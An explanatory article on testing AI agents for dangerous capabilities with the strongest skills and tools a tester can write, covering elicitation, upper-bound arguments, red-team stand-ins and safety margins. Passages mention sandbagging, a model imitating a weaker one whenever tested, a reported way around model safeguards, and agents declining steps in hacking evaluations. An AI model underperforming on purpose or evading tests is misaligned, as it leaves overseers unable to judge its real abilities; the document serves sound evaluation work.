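# Testing AI agents with the strongest skills and tools an evaluator can write or find

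## What are agent skills, and why would a tester write them?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI system can open when a task requires it. Skills matter to people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because a system that fails a task without help may pass it with the right instructions, and anyone can write those instructions after the system's release. Some testers therefore write or collect the strongest skills they can before testing.

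In an invented example, a rainfall club gives a language model a year of daily readings from twelve volunteers and asks for monthly totals in the layout that a national archive accepts. The model adds correctly but makes two mistakes. The volunteers empty their gauges at nine in the morning, so by convention each reading counts for the day before, and the model puts the first reading of every month in the wrong total. It also fails to flag the large Monday figures from volunteers who were away for the weekend, which the archive wants flagged. A club member then writes two pages of instructions telling the model to move every reading back a day, flag the Monday figures, and run the archive's checking program before handing in the file. With those instructions and no retraining, the same model produces a file that the archive accepts.

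A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, uses a tool, receives the result and chooses again. A tool is a program or service the agent can call, such as a command line, a browser or a network scanner. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. In the rainfall case, the archive's checking program is a tool, and the harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output to the model. The two pages become a skill once they are in a folder where the agent can find them.

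### What the folder holds

The common format for skills comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced it in October and compared a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee. In December, Anthropic made the format an open standard that other companies' agents can support.

The Agent Skills standard's *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, in any layout. Alongside SKILL.md, the author may include scripts (small programs the agent can run), reference documents, and assets such as templates and lookup tables.

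Even when an agent has fifty skills installed, the harness first shows the model only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word piece, the unit in which models process text). When a task seems to match a description, the agent opens the body of that skill's SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if the task requires them. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. When a user wants a form filled in, Claude reads the SKILL.md, follows a pointer to a second file that deals only with forms, and then fills in the form. The folder also contains a script that extracts every field from a form, and Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF.

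Most skills are short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 public skill folders and found that the median SKILL.md was roughly 1,200 tokens, close to the length of the club's two pages.

The model judges whether a skill's description fits the task, and no other program checks that judgement. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitSkills* that a vague description can keep a skill from loading, and that unclear instructions can cause an agent to make mistakes without any error message. A tester who installs an excellent skill with a poor description may therefore end up measuring the model without the skill.

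### How a skill differs from a prompt, a tool and fine-tuning

A prompt is text that a user or developer places in front of the model. The club member could have pasted the two pages into one, and for a single job that would have worked just as well. Over many jobs, though, a standing prompt takes up room on every turn, even when it is irrelevant to the task. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as a skill only if it forms a separate package, loads on demand and explains how to do something. A general instruction to answer in a certain file format doesn't qualify, because it is present from the start of every session, whereas a procedure for one kind of code repair does if it enters the prompt only when that kind of code turns up.

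A tool performs one operation through a fixed interface and decides nothing. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an overview of research on agent skills, give a formal definition that brings out the contrast. They write a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that turns observations into actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill. A bare tool has the interface and little else. A SKILL.md file fits the scheme loosely: the description does the work of C, the body that of π, and the name supplies part of R. The format has no field for T, so an author who wants the agent to stop at the right moment must put that into the instructions. The boundary also blurs in practice, since a skill can bundle scripts that the agent then runs as tools. For a tester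 who prepares both, little hangs on where exactly the line falls.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. It requires training examples, computing power and access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one. Procedures taught this way also go out of date. Badhe and colleagues note that the routines agents need depend on software and office conventions, which change faster than anyone retrains a model. A skill is a set of files that leaves the weights unchanged, so its author can correct it quickly and use it with a different model.

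What a model can do can therefore change after its release. Even if the developer keeps the weights secret and refuses all fine-tuning, a subscriber can still write a skill in a text editor.

### How many skills are there?

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much skills help agents. For this, they counted 2,014,000 public skills in spring 2026: 1,773,213 from marketplaces, 234,896 directly from GitHub (the main site for sharing code) and similar sources, and 5,891 from partner organisations. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill that is on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. Their previous snapshot, from January, contained about 37,000 skills.

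Other counts are similar. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports 1,640,440 skills, with very few exact copies, on a single marketplace, SkillsMP, on 6 June. In July Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories. Half were byte-for-byte copies of another file, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. Even that is a lower bound, because GitHub's search leaves out private repositories and many inactive ones. Two million is therefore a fair round number for the middle of 2026, though it doesn't measure how many of these skills are any good.

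For a tester, the lack of order among public skills may matter more than their number. Skills have no central registry, and people spread them by copying folders between repositories, so anyone looking for the best public skill for a task has no complete catalogue to search. A search done in January would also have missed most of what was available by May.

### Why a tester would write them

Before a model's release, its developer or an outside evaluator may test whether it can do things that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a computer network. The result informs decisions about safeguards and the release. The test examines the model as it is today, but those decisions concern what people will do with it over the following months, partly with skills and tools that nobody has written yet. A tester who had run the bare model on the rainfall task would have reported that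 it could not prepare archive files, and one club member would have proved that report wrong in an afternoon.

Ready-made harnesses can mislead in the same way. A harmless example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model scored 99.9% in an OpenAI harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second run also cost less ($18,817 against $26,098) and relied on documented features that any developer can use.

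Outsiders have produced such jumps with models they did not make. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA then built its own agent system around the model and reported 100%. NVIDIA's run seems to have covered only the benchmark's public games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. In both cases the gain came from the harness, not a written procedure, but they are evidence that a fixed model's score can change substantially after release. SkillsBench provides more direct evidence about skills. In its tests, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

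Elicitation is what testers call the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists some techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Under-elicitation means that a model scores lower on a test than it could with better skills, tools, harness or budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, because the score then does not measure the capability in question. Sandbagging can produce the same low score, but it is deliberate underperformance by the model rather than a shortcoming of the test.

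There is always some better setup that a tester has not tried, so the tester has to decide which threat actor's abilities the score should estimate. The tester defines this actor by expertise, money and time. UK AISI similarly distinguishes actors by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A criminal group with paid staff would bring very different skills to the same model than a lone amateur with a subscription, so a test built around the amateur is a poor guide to what the group could do.

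The tester first names a threat actor, then writes or finds the strongest skills and tools that this actor could plausibly have (best-case skills, for short) and installs them in the agent. After that, the tester runs the test and uses the score to estimate the ceiling, the highest performance that the actor could reach with that model.

This way of testing comes partly from general work on elicitation that predates the skill format. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed tools, prompting methods and other additions made after a model's main training. Most of the additions they surveyed improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they warned that a wide range of actors could make them. Rules for developers have since taken up the idea. The European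 Union's code of practice for AI, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), asks signatories for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes connecting the model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

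METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed early guidance. It recommended that a score reflect what people could reach with a plausible amount of improvement after training, but acknowledged that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling can achieve once a model is in wide use. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet tested them in a full evaluation.

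If a model failed because it lacked advice that would help on every task, such as how its own tools work, METR told testers to fix the failure and count the model as capable. If it lacked a hint specific to one task, the failure counted as real, because no single text in the prompt could supply such hints for all tasks. That reason does not apply to an agent that loads skills on demand, which can keep a hundred specialised procedures available for about 10,000 tokens and open the one that fits. An outsider can now write a two-page skill to fill many gaps that a tester in 2024 could reasonably have scored as limits of the model, including the rainfall club's.

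The other part of the practice is adapted from newer research on skills themselves. Li and colleagues studied whether skills help the agents that load them, and by how much. A tester can also compare the same agent with and without skills, but needs the strongest skills that a particular threat actor could use.

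## Can a test with the strongest known skills show a ceiling?

A test score by itself shows only that the model can do at least that well with the skills the tester gave it. To treat the score as a ceiling, the tester must also claim that the threat actor could not have found better skills.

S(k, b) is the score a given model gets with skill set k and token budget b (S now stands for a score, not a skill). The skill set includes any tools, and the budget is the amount of text, in tokens, that the agent may process in one attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim which omits the elicitation behind it is really a claim about one testing configuration. This is a good reason to keep k and b explicit.

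Two quantities matter:

ceiling = max S(k, b) over every (k, b) the threat actor could use

measured best = max S(k, b) over every (k, b) the tester tried

The tester knows the measured best and would like to know the ceiling. Any of three relations can hold between them.

| Measured best is | When this happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| below the ceiling | The actor could use a combination that the tester never ran and that beats everything the tester did run | An attacker who used to run hospital networks writes a procedure that the tester did not think of |
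| equal to the ceiling | The tester ran the actor's best combination, and nothing else the tester ran scored higher | The actor can only download public skills, and the tester ran them all |
| above the ceiling | The tester's best combination beats everything within the actor's reach | The tester's specialists write a skill that a lone amateur could neither write nor find |

The score looks the same in all three cases. The measured best is a lower bound on the ceiling if the actor could have used everything the tester tried, and an upper bound if the tester tried everything the actor could use. A tester can easily meet the first condition by avoiding exotic resources. Hardly anyone can meet the second by brute force, because that would mean trying every text the actor might write.

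Some writers use "upper bound" more loosely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses the term for the best performance agents can achieve under favourable conditions, such as when a person helps them past a CAPTCHA. Someone else may still beat the best result a tester measures under such conditions.

### What five scores show

Suppose a tester runs an agent on a set of network-intrusion tasks with five different skill sets and the same token budget each time. The agent scores 41, 47, 50, 44 and 50 percent. An attacker can pick the best set, so the relevant score is 50 percent rather than the average of 46.4. The tester can report that an actor with either of the two best sets would reach about 50 percent on tasks like these.

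The figure is approximate because chance affects each score. If each score rests on 200 attempts, its standard error is roughly 3.5 percentage points, so the set that scored 47 may be just as good as the two that scored 50. The highest of five scores also tends to be slightly lucky, so a fresh run would probably score a little lower.

"No more than 50 percent" is a much bigger claim, because it also covers every skill set that the actor could use but the tester did not try. The repeated 50 might mean that performance has levelled off, but if the same two people wrote both skill sets, the same gap in their knowledge may have limited both results.

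What the tester needs is a reason to think that the search would have turned up a better skill set if there had been one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a failed search is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the thing sought exists, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed if the thing does not exist. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that it exists by

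[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur writes about harmful output from models, but the formula also applies to skills. Suppose the tester initially thinks it as likely as not that the actor could find a skill set scoring well above 50, and that false finds never happen, so q₀ is zero. If each of the five attempts had an even chance of finding such a set if one exists (q₁ = 0.5), five failures lower the probability that one exists to 3%. If each attempt had only a 10% chance, the probability is still 37%. The five scores are the same in both cases, so the tester can't use them to determine which value of q₁ is right.

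A tester could estimate q₁ by taking a skill known to work well, hiding it from a second team, and seeing how often that team writes something as good. The estimate would apply only to the kind of skill that somebody has already thought of. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and five skill sets written in the same office are hardly independent.

Kaur also warns about claims that don't specify a threat actor. If the question is whether a model could produce some output under any elicitation, failing to elicit that output is almost no evidence that the model can't produce it, however many trials the tester runs. Naming an actor makes the question answerable because it limits which skill sets count.

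The missing premise is part of a wider form of reasoning called a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument a safety case can use, one of which is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* sets out an inability argument for cyber attacks, in which the developer identifies ways the model could do harm, derives test tasks from them, fixes the test settings, and links the results back to the claim of safety. The claim "no more than 50" depends on the third step, where someone has to defend the choice of skills and budget. AISI describes the template as a proof of concept that covers only some of the arguments a full safety case would need.

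### The red team as a stand-in

An argument from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research could supply the premise. Its paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. The developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real one, gets the best performance it can from the model, and extrapolates from the result to the original measure.

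For misuse by people, the post calls the third step human-bounding elicitation. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for the people the developer is worried about. If the team is at least as capable as those people, it should be able to get whatever they could out of the model. In the notation above, the measured best is at or above the ceiling once the team finds one combination at least as good as the actor's best, so the team doesn't have to try everything the actor could use.

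Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the likely lone attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. The open-source community as a whole is much more capable than the team and keeps publishing better ways to fine-tune and equip models. But the contractors can read the same publications as the terrorists, so the team should keep its lead. Evaluators can then judge the bound by comparing the two groups' labour and skill, which is much easier than listing every possible skill set.

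The argument holds only for what the post calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When methods improve, a red team that used the older ones no longer represents a current attacker, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. It suggests that developers forecast how much the methods will improve and repeat the test at intervals, treating each interval as a stationary deployment. Repeated tests help as long as the model stays secure on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still react to a bad result.

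Comparing labour and skill is reasonable, since a stronger team will usually write better skills, but the bound depends on which skills the team finds. It can still miss one that a weaker attacker happens to know from an old job, and an attacker does not need a large staff to write a two-page skill.

Real tests may also involve much less labour than the example. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In 20 days, a team of five would work 100 person-days, less than half as many as one attacker working alone for a year.

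Human-bounding elicitation also assumes that the model performs as well for the red team as it would for the attacker. It might not, for example if it is sandbagging. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem that needs its own kind of elicitation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal reason why better skills cannot solve it.

Mahran describes a model by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore some of them and answer exactly as a weaker model would, while thorough testing will expose a model that draws coarser distinctions, because it cannot fake the ones it lacks. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can show that it doesn't only if the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating. The proof concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient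 for an ability. It still limits the red-team argument, because even 100 contractors cannot expose a model that imitates a weaker one perfectly whenever it is tested.

### The objection: tests give lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a system can do. They accept that a success proves an ability, but argue that a failure proves little because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71%, with one attempt at each flaw.

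They also point out that models can learn from material in the prompt. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task, or narrowly fails at all of them, might learn what it lacks while doing the task. A skill is a convenient way to supply that material.

Barnett and Thiergart grant, though, that testers could in principle assess an existing model's misuse risk, provided they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Only abilities that people can draw out matter for misuse, so testers need not measure the model's full potential. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they are much less confident about states, which have money and specialists. States' real abilities are also classified, so a tester cannot tell what standard to meet. They consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or under-elicit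 the model's abilities.

The two positions are closer than they first appear because they use "upper bound" to mean different things. Barnett and Thiergart deny that testing can bound the best that anyone could ever get out of a model, and they are right, since no finite list of trials can do that. Redwood Research claims that testing can bound what a particular set of people could get out of the model over a particular period. Both sides say this requires testers who can match or beat the attackers, and both think it feasible when the attackers are lone amateurs. The remaining dispute is a factual one about whether real test teams are good enough, and at any given time they can be good enough to match amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service.

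The five scores can support a ceiling of about 50 percent for lone amateurs over the next few months, if the team that wrote the skills was clearly stronger than those amateurs, looked hard for better skills and had a cooperative model. They don't support that ceiling for a state, or for two years from now.

### Public weights, many searchers and withdrawal

Publishing the weights weakens the bound in several ways. Testers at a company often have advantages that outsiders lack, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart note that these advantages disappear if the weights leak or the developer releases them, because attackers are then in nearly the same position as the testers. Attackers also have more tools and methods available, and the number keeps growing after the developer can no longer respond.

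OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a test close to the stand-in method. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the adversary's role and used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

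The test is a fairly convincing bound on what that adversary could do with the methods of August 2025, but it cannot cover what people have since learned to do with the same weights. Wallace and colleagues seem to have recognized this problem, since they gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do with other models. A developer can answer that question without knowing the exact ceiling. However, they did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated them, which if anything made the risk added by gpt-oss look larger.

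Many weak outsiders can together be more likely than a strong red team to find a powerful skill. Suppose the red team has a 50% chance of finding it and each outsider has a 1% chance. If 300 outsiders search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real searches overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but people had already published around two million skills by mid-2026, and some outsiders now have agents write and refine skills automatically.

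If the finder publishes the skill instead of keeping it private, every attacker can use it, including those who could never have written it. Redwood Research is right that the red team can then download it too, but the old score remains too low until the team runs the test again.

A developer that can withdraw a model only has to show that a ceiling will hold until the next test, plus the time it takes to notice a problem and act. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had shut both off for all customers by 13 June. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* by Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a newly found way around the models'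 safeguards, which mostly consisted of asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but every legitimate customer lost access too. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any such trick, so it is unclear how much danger the shutdown averted. Withdrawing a model also cannot undo past attacks or stop people from using stolen weights.

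Riegler and colleagues regard a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with a better harness or more computing power may exceed it. Although their paper stresses the limits of restricting access to a model, they concede that this uncertainty is the best argument for doing so. If a developer cannot tell what others will get out of a model, keeping control of it is a sensible precaution. Developers lose that control when they publish the weights, so the paper concludes that thorough testing has to come before release.

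### The safety margin

Testers can also allow for what they may have missed by adding a safety margin to the score. Let D be the score at which a developer would consider the model dangerous, and m the margin. The developer then treats the model as below the danger level only if

measured best + m < D

If a model's measured best is 50 and the danger level is 70, the model passes with a margin of 15, because 65 is less than 70, but fails with a margin of 25. Adding a margin turns a lower bound into a usable decision rule, and the developer has to state how much under-elicitation the decision can tolerate. The rule is safe only if the margin is at least as large as the gap between the measured best and the ceiling, and nobody has measured that gap.

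The European Commission's chapter requires developers who sign it to include a margin for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. It does not specify the size of the margin, but signatories have to explain the one they chose and name the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they also generally have to update the report at least every six months, which is similar to Redwood Research's repeated tests.

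Past gains are a poor guide to the size of m because they vary widely. Expert-written skills added 16.6 points on average in SkillsBench, while the new harness added 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Both figures also compare a well-equipped agent with a poorly equipped one, and a tester who has already installed best-case skills has presumably captured much of that gain. A better guide would be a record of how far outsiders later beat the best efforts of serious testers, but little such evidence exists. METR (2024) tried to estimate the effect of modest extra elicitation, but it described the results as preliminary and rough, and its agents were built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

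A margin in percentage points can also be too small when a task has many steps. For example, if an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on nine steps but only 5% of the time on the other will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. A two-page skill that brings the weak step up to 95% raises the overall rate to about 60%, far more than a 20-point margin would cover. Scoring each step separately would have shown the tester that one weak step caused most of the failures.

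Some developers build in a safety margin by setting the warning threshold at an easier task, which they expect models to master before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that models may not gain the abilities in that order, and that a single improvement in elicitation could bring out both at once. A tester can instead deliberately exceed the threat actor's resources, with better skill writers and a larger token budget than the actor could afford. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, which helped them estimate an upper bound on what novices could do. This kind of margin is easier to defend than a number of points added to the score, because the tester can describe exactly what the extra effort was. However, the measured best may be well above the real ceiling, so a developer that relies on it may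 hold back a model that the actor could never have misused.

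## How does a tester choose and write the skills?

The tester finds out what the agent gets wrong without help, writes or collects instructions to prevent those mistakes, and then measures how the agent performs with them on tasks that nobody consulted during the writing. The method comes from METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines. METR advised evaluators to improve an agent on one suite of tasks, sort its failures by how easy they were to fix, and take the score from a second suite. METR had fine-tuning and better harnesses in mind rather than skills.

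UK AISI has turned its own practice into a checklist. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They keep test data from leaking into the material they use to improve the agent, fix glaring failures, provide suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful attempts, and match the elicitation to the attacker they have in mind.

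A harmless example with invented figures illustrates each step. A laboratory owns a spectrometer, which measures how much light passes through a sample. A tester wants to know how well an outsider could get an agent to turn the spectrometer's raw files into dye concentrations. An answer passes if it is within 2% of the true value.

### Setting the limits and splitting the tasks

The tester first uses the threat actor's skills and resources to set limits on the test team. In the example, the actor is a chemistry graduate who cannot program, pays for a $200 subscription and has two weeks. The tester therefore recruits a chemist with years of experience on such instruments, allows ten working days, and sets a token budget that the subscription would cover. The chemist knows more than the graduate, as the red-team argument requires.

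It helps to write the plan down at this point. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, recommends preregistration, in which evaluators draft and approve both the experiments and the report of results before they start working on the model. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, but it says most of its advice should apply to many of them.

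Next, the tester splits the tasks into three parts that must not overlap. NAAIMES credits UK AISI with this split: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody may look at the last part during tuning. The guide lists tuning on the same data that produces the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The spectrometer tester has 100 tasks and uses 4 for trying things out, 71 for tuning (the development set), and 25 for the final score (the held-out tasks).

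A random split could still leak information between its parts. Two files from the same afternoon share calibration values, so a number copied from one would reveal some of the other's contents. The tester therefore keeps all the files from one session in the same part.

The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more. A tester with a thousand tasks could hold out far more than a quarter of them and get a more precise final score.

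### The baseline and the transcripts

The baseline agent should be competent. METR asked for the best available harness, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. If the agent follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than an older model did, the tester should improve the setup before writing any skills.

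In the example, the tester finds from the four exploratory tasks that the harness cuts off every file after 2,000 lines. The tester fixes this, then lets the agent attempt each development task once. The agent passes 17 of 71.

That score does not explain the other 54 attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs and under-elicitation among the problems with relying on pass rates alone, so the tester has to read what the agent did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling both passes and failures of different lengths when there are too many transcripts to read. It also recommends looking at attempts that hit a limit and suspiciously quick successes, where the agent may have found a shortcut.

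They advise fixing faults in the environment first, because an agent that lacks a tool can appear to lack an ability. A tester can also mistake unwillingness for inability. In their example, models scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" caught only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. Better hacking instructions would probably have helped little in those attempts.

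The spectrometer tester has few enough failures to read them all, and notes where each attempt first went wrong. In 31 of them, the agent ignored the dark reading, which is the count the detector gives with the lamp off. The instrument writes it after the last scan, at the very end of the file. In one attempt the reference count was 50,000, the sample count 7,000 and the dark reading 2,000. The correct absorbance, which is proportional to concentration, is

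log₁₀[(50,000 − 2,000) / (7,000 − 2,000)] = 0.98

The agent calculated log₁₀(50,000 / 7,000) = 0.85, so its concentration was 13% too low.

In another 12 attempts, the agent used readings from a saturated detector, one that had reached its maximum count, when it should have switched to the diluted sample. Four attempts ended early because the harness's time limit was too low. In the last seven, the agent misidentified one dye in an unlabelled mixture, though not the same dye each time.

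### Sorting the failures

METR divided failures into three kinds and gave each its own treatment.

| Kind of failure | What defines it | METR's example | What the tester does if it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any task | The agent's code accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
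| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it if an honest attempt on the development set did not carry over |

On the development set, the tester works on all three. METR advised continuing until no spurious failures remain and the tester has addressed either every major type of failure or, if new ones keep appearing, the five biggest causes. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct many spurious failures, in which the agent keeps erring in the same direction. For example, an agent might always assume that a task must be easier than it looks.

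The four time-limit failures in the example are plainly spurious. The tester raises the limit and reruns them, and one passes, so the baseline becomes 18 of 71. The 43 failures involving dark readings and saturation are harder to classify. METR would have counted them as real because they come from missing facts about one kind of file, but a skill can supply those facts. The tester therefore has to ask whether a written procedure would have prevented each failure.

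The chemist can answer this by trying to write an instruction that would have prevented the mistake and would also apply to unseen files. One sentence is enough for dark readings, and another for saturation. The chemist recognises the dyes in the mixtures from long experience but can't write a rule for it, so the tester classes those seven mistakes as real until someone else thinks of one.

METR's *Resources*, an overview of the guidelines, points out that such judgements can make the final score too low or too high. The score will be too low if the tester mistakes a fixable failure for a real one, or if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure. It will be too high if the tester treats a real failure as spurious. For instance, counting the seven mixture attempts as successes would add ten points to the development score without making the agent better at identifying dyes.

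METR therefore wanted a third party to be able to read the final transcripts and confirm that every failure had an explanation and a defensible category. It also considered it evidence of gaming if a score fell substantially after evaluators excluded or reran attempts. These checks are worth keeping, but METR never confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups, and two careful testers could disagree about how to categorize many failures.

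### Writing the skill

Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends that ordinary users work in a similar order: run the model without a skill, note where it fails, build at least a few tests around those gaps, and write just enough to close them. The author should assume the model already has general knowledge and leave out anything it doesn't need. Fragile steps need exact commands, while a task with many good solutions needs only general direction. SKILL.md should link directly to every reference file, because Claude may read only the beginning of a file it reaches through another one.

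The chemist's skill looks like this in outline:

```
name: reading-spectrometer-files
description: Calculates dye concentrations from raw
  spectrometer files. Use when a task supplies .spr files
  or asks for absorbance or concentration.

1. Find the dark reading. It follows the last scan.
2. Subtract it from the sample and reference counts
   before dividing one by the other.
3. If any count you need has reached 65,535, the detector
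   is saturated. Use the diluted sample and multiply the
   result by the dilution factor.
4. Run scripts/check_blank.py. A blank sample should give
   a concentration near zero. If not, go back to step 1.
```

The text does not explain absorbance because the model can already work with the concept. Its fourth step lets the agent catch its own mistakes. The graduate in the example cannot program but could ask the agent to write the checking script, so including the script does not take the test beyond what the graduate could do.

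An error stated confidently in a skill can badly mislead an agent. Li and colleagues describe a SkillsBench task in which the agent had to calculate a mass from a 3D scan. In one condition, the agent used a skill written by a separate session of the model. The skill stated as fact that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script included a thousandfold conversion. In both attempts they audited, the agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, although every other step was correct. The expert-written skill for the same task included a warning against assuming millimetres. The file may have been ambiguous, though, because the maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well. Either way, an author who writes a unit into a skill should first test it on a sample with a known answer.

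### Where does a method become an answer?

A skill may teach a method for a class of tasks, but it must not contain the answer to any of them. If it does, the test measures how well the agent copies. An outsider with a new problem has no answer to copy, so the score would exaggerate what that person could do with the agent.

SkillsBench enforces this rule in several ways. Contributors take skills from public repositories or draw on earlier professional experience, and write them independently of the benchmark's tasks. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent being tested must find the right one itself. An AI agent checks each submission for leaks from the task into the skill, and the project rejects any submission that fails. A maintainer then spends at least half an hour reviewing each submission that passes the automatic checks, and considers, among other things, whether the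 skill would be useful for similar tasks outside the benchmark.

The leak check looks for file names, fixed values, copied commands and expected outputs. Here is roughly what it would allow and reject in the spectrometer skill.

| What the check looks for | Gives away an answer | Teaches a method |
|---|---|---|
| File names | "Open river_07.spr and use the second scan" | "Open the .spr file and use the scan labelled as the sample" |
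| Fixed values | "The dark reading is 2,000" | "The dark reading follows the last scan" |
| Copied commands | The exact commands that solve one task | A script that accepts any file from the instrument |
| Expected outputs | "The result should be about 4.1 milligrams per litre" | "A blank sample should give a result near zero" |

The chemist's skill contains one fixed value, 65,535, which is acceptable because it is the detector's maximum and so applies to every file the instrument produces.

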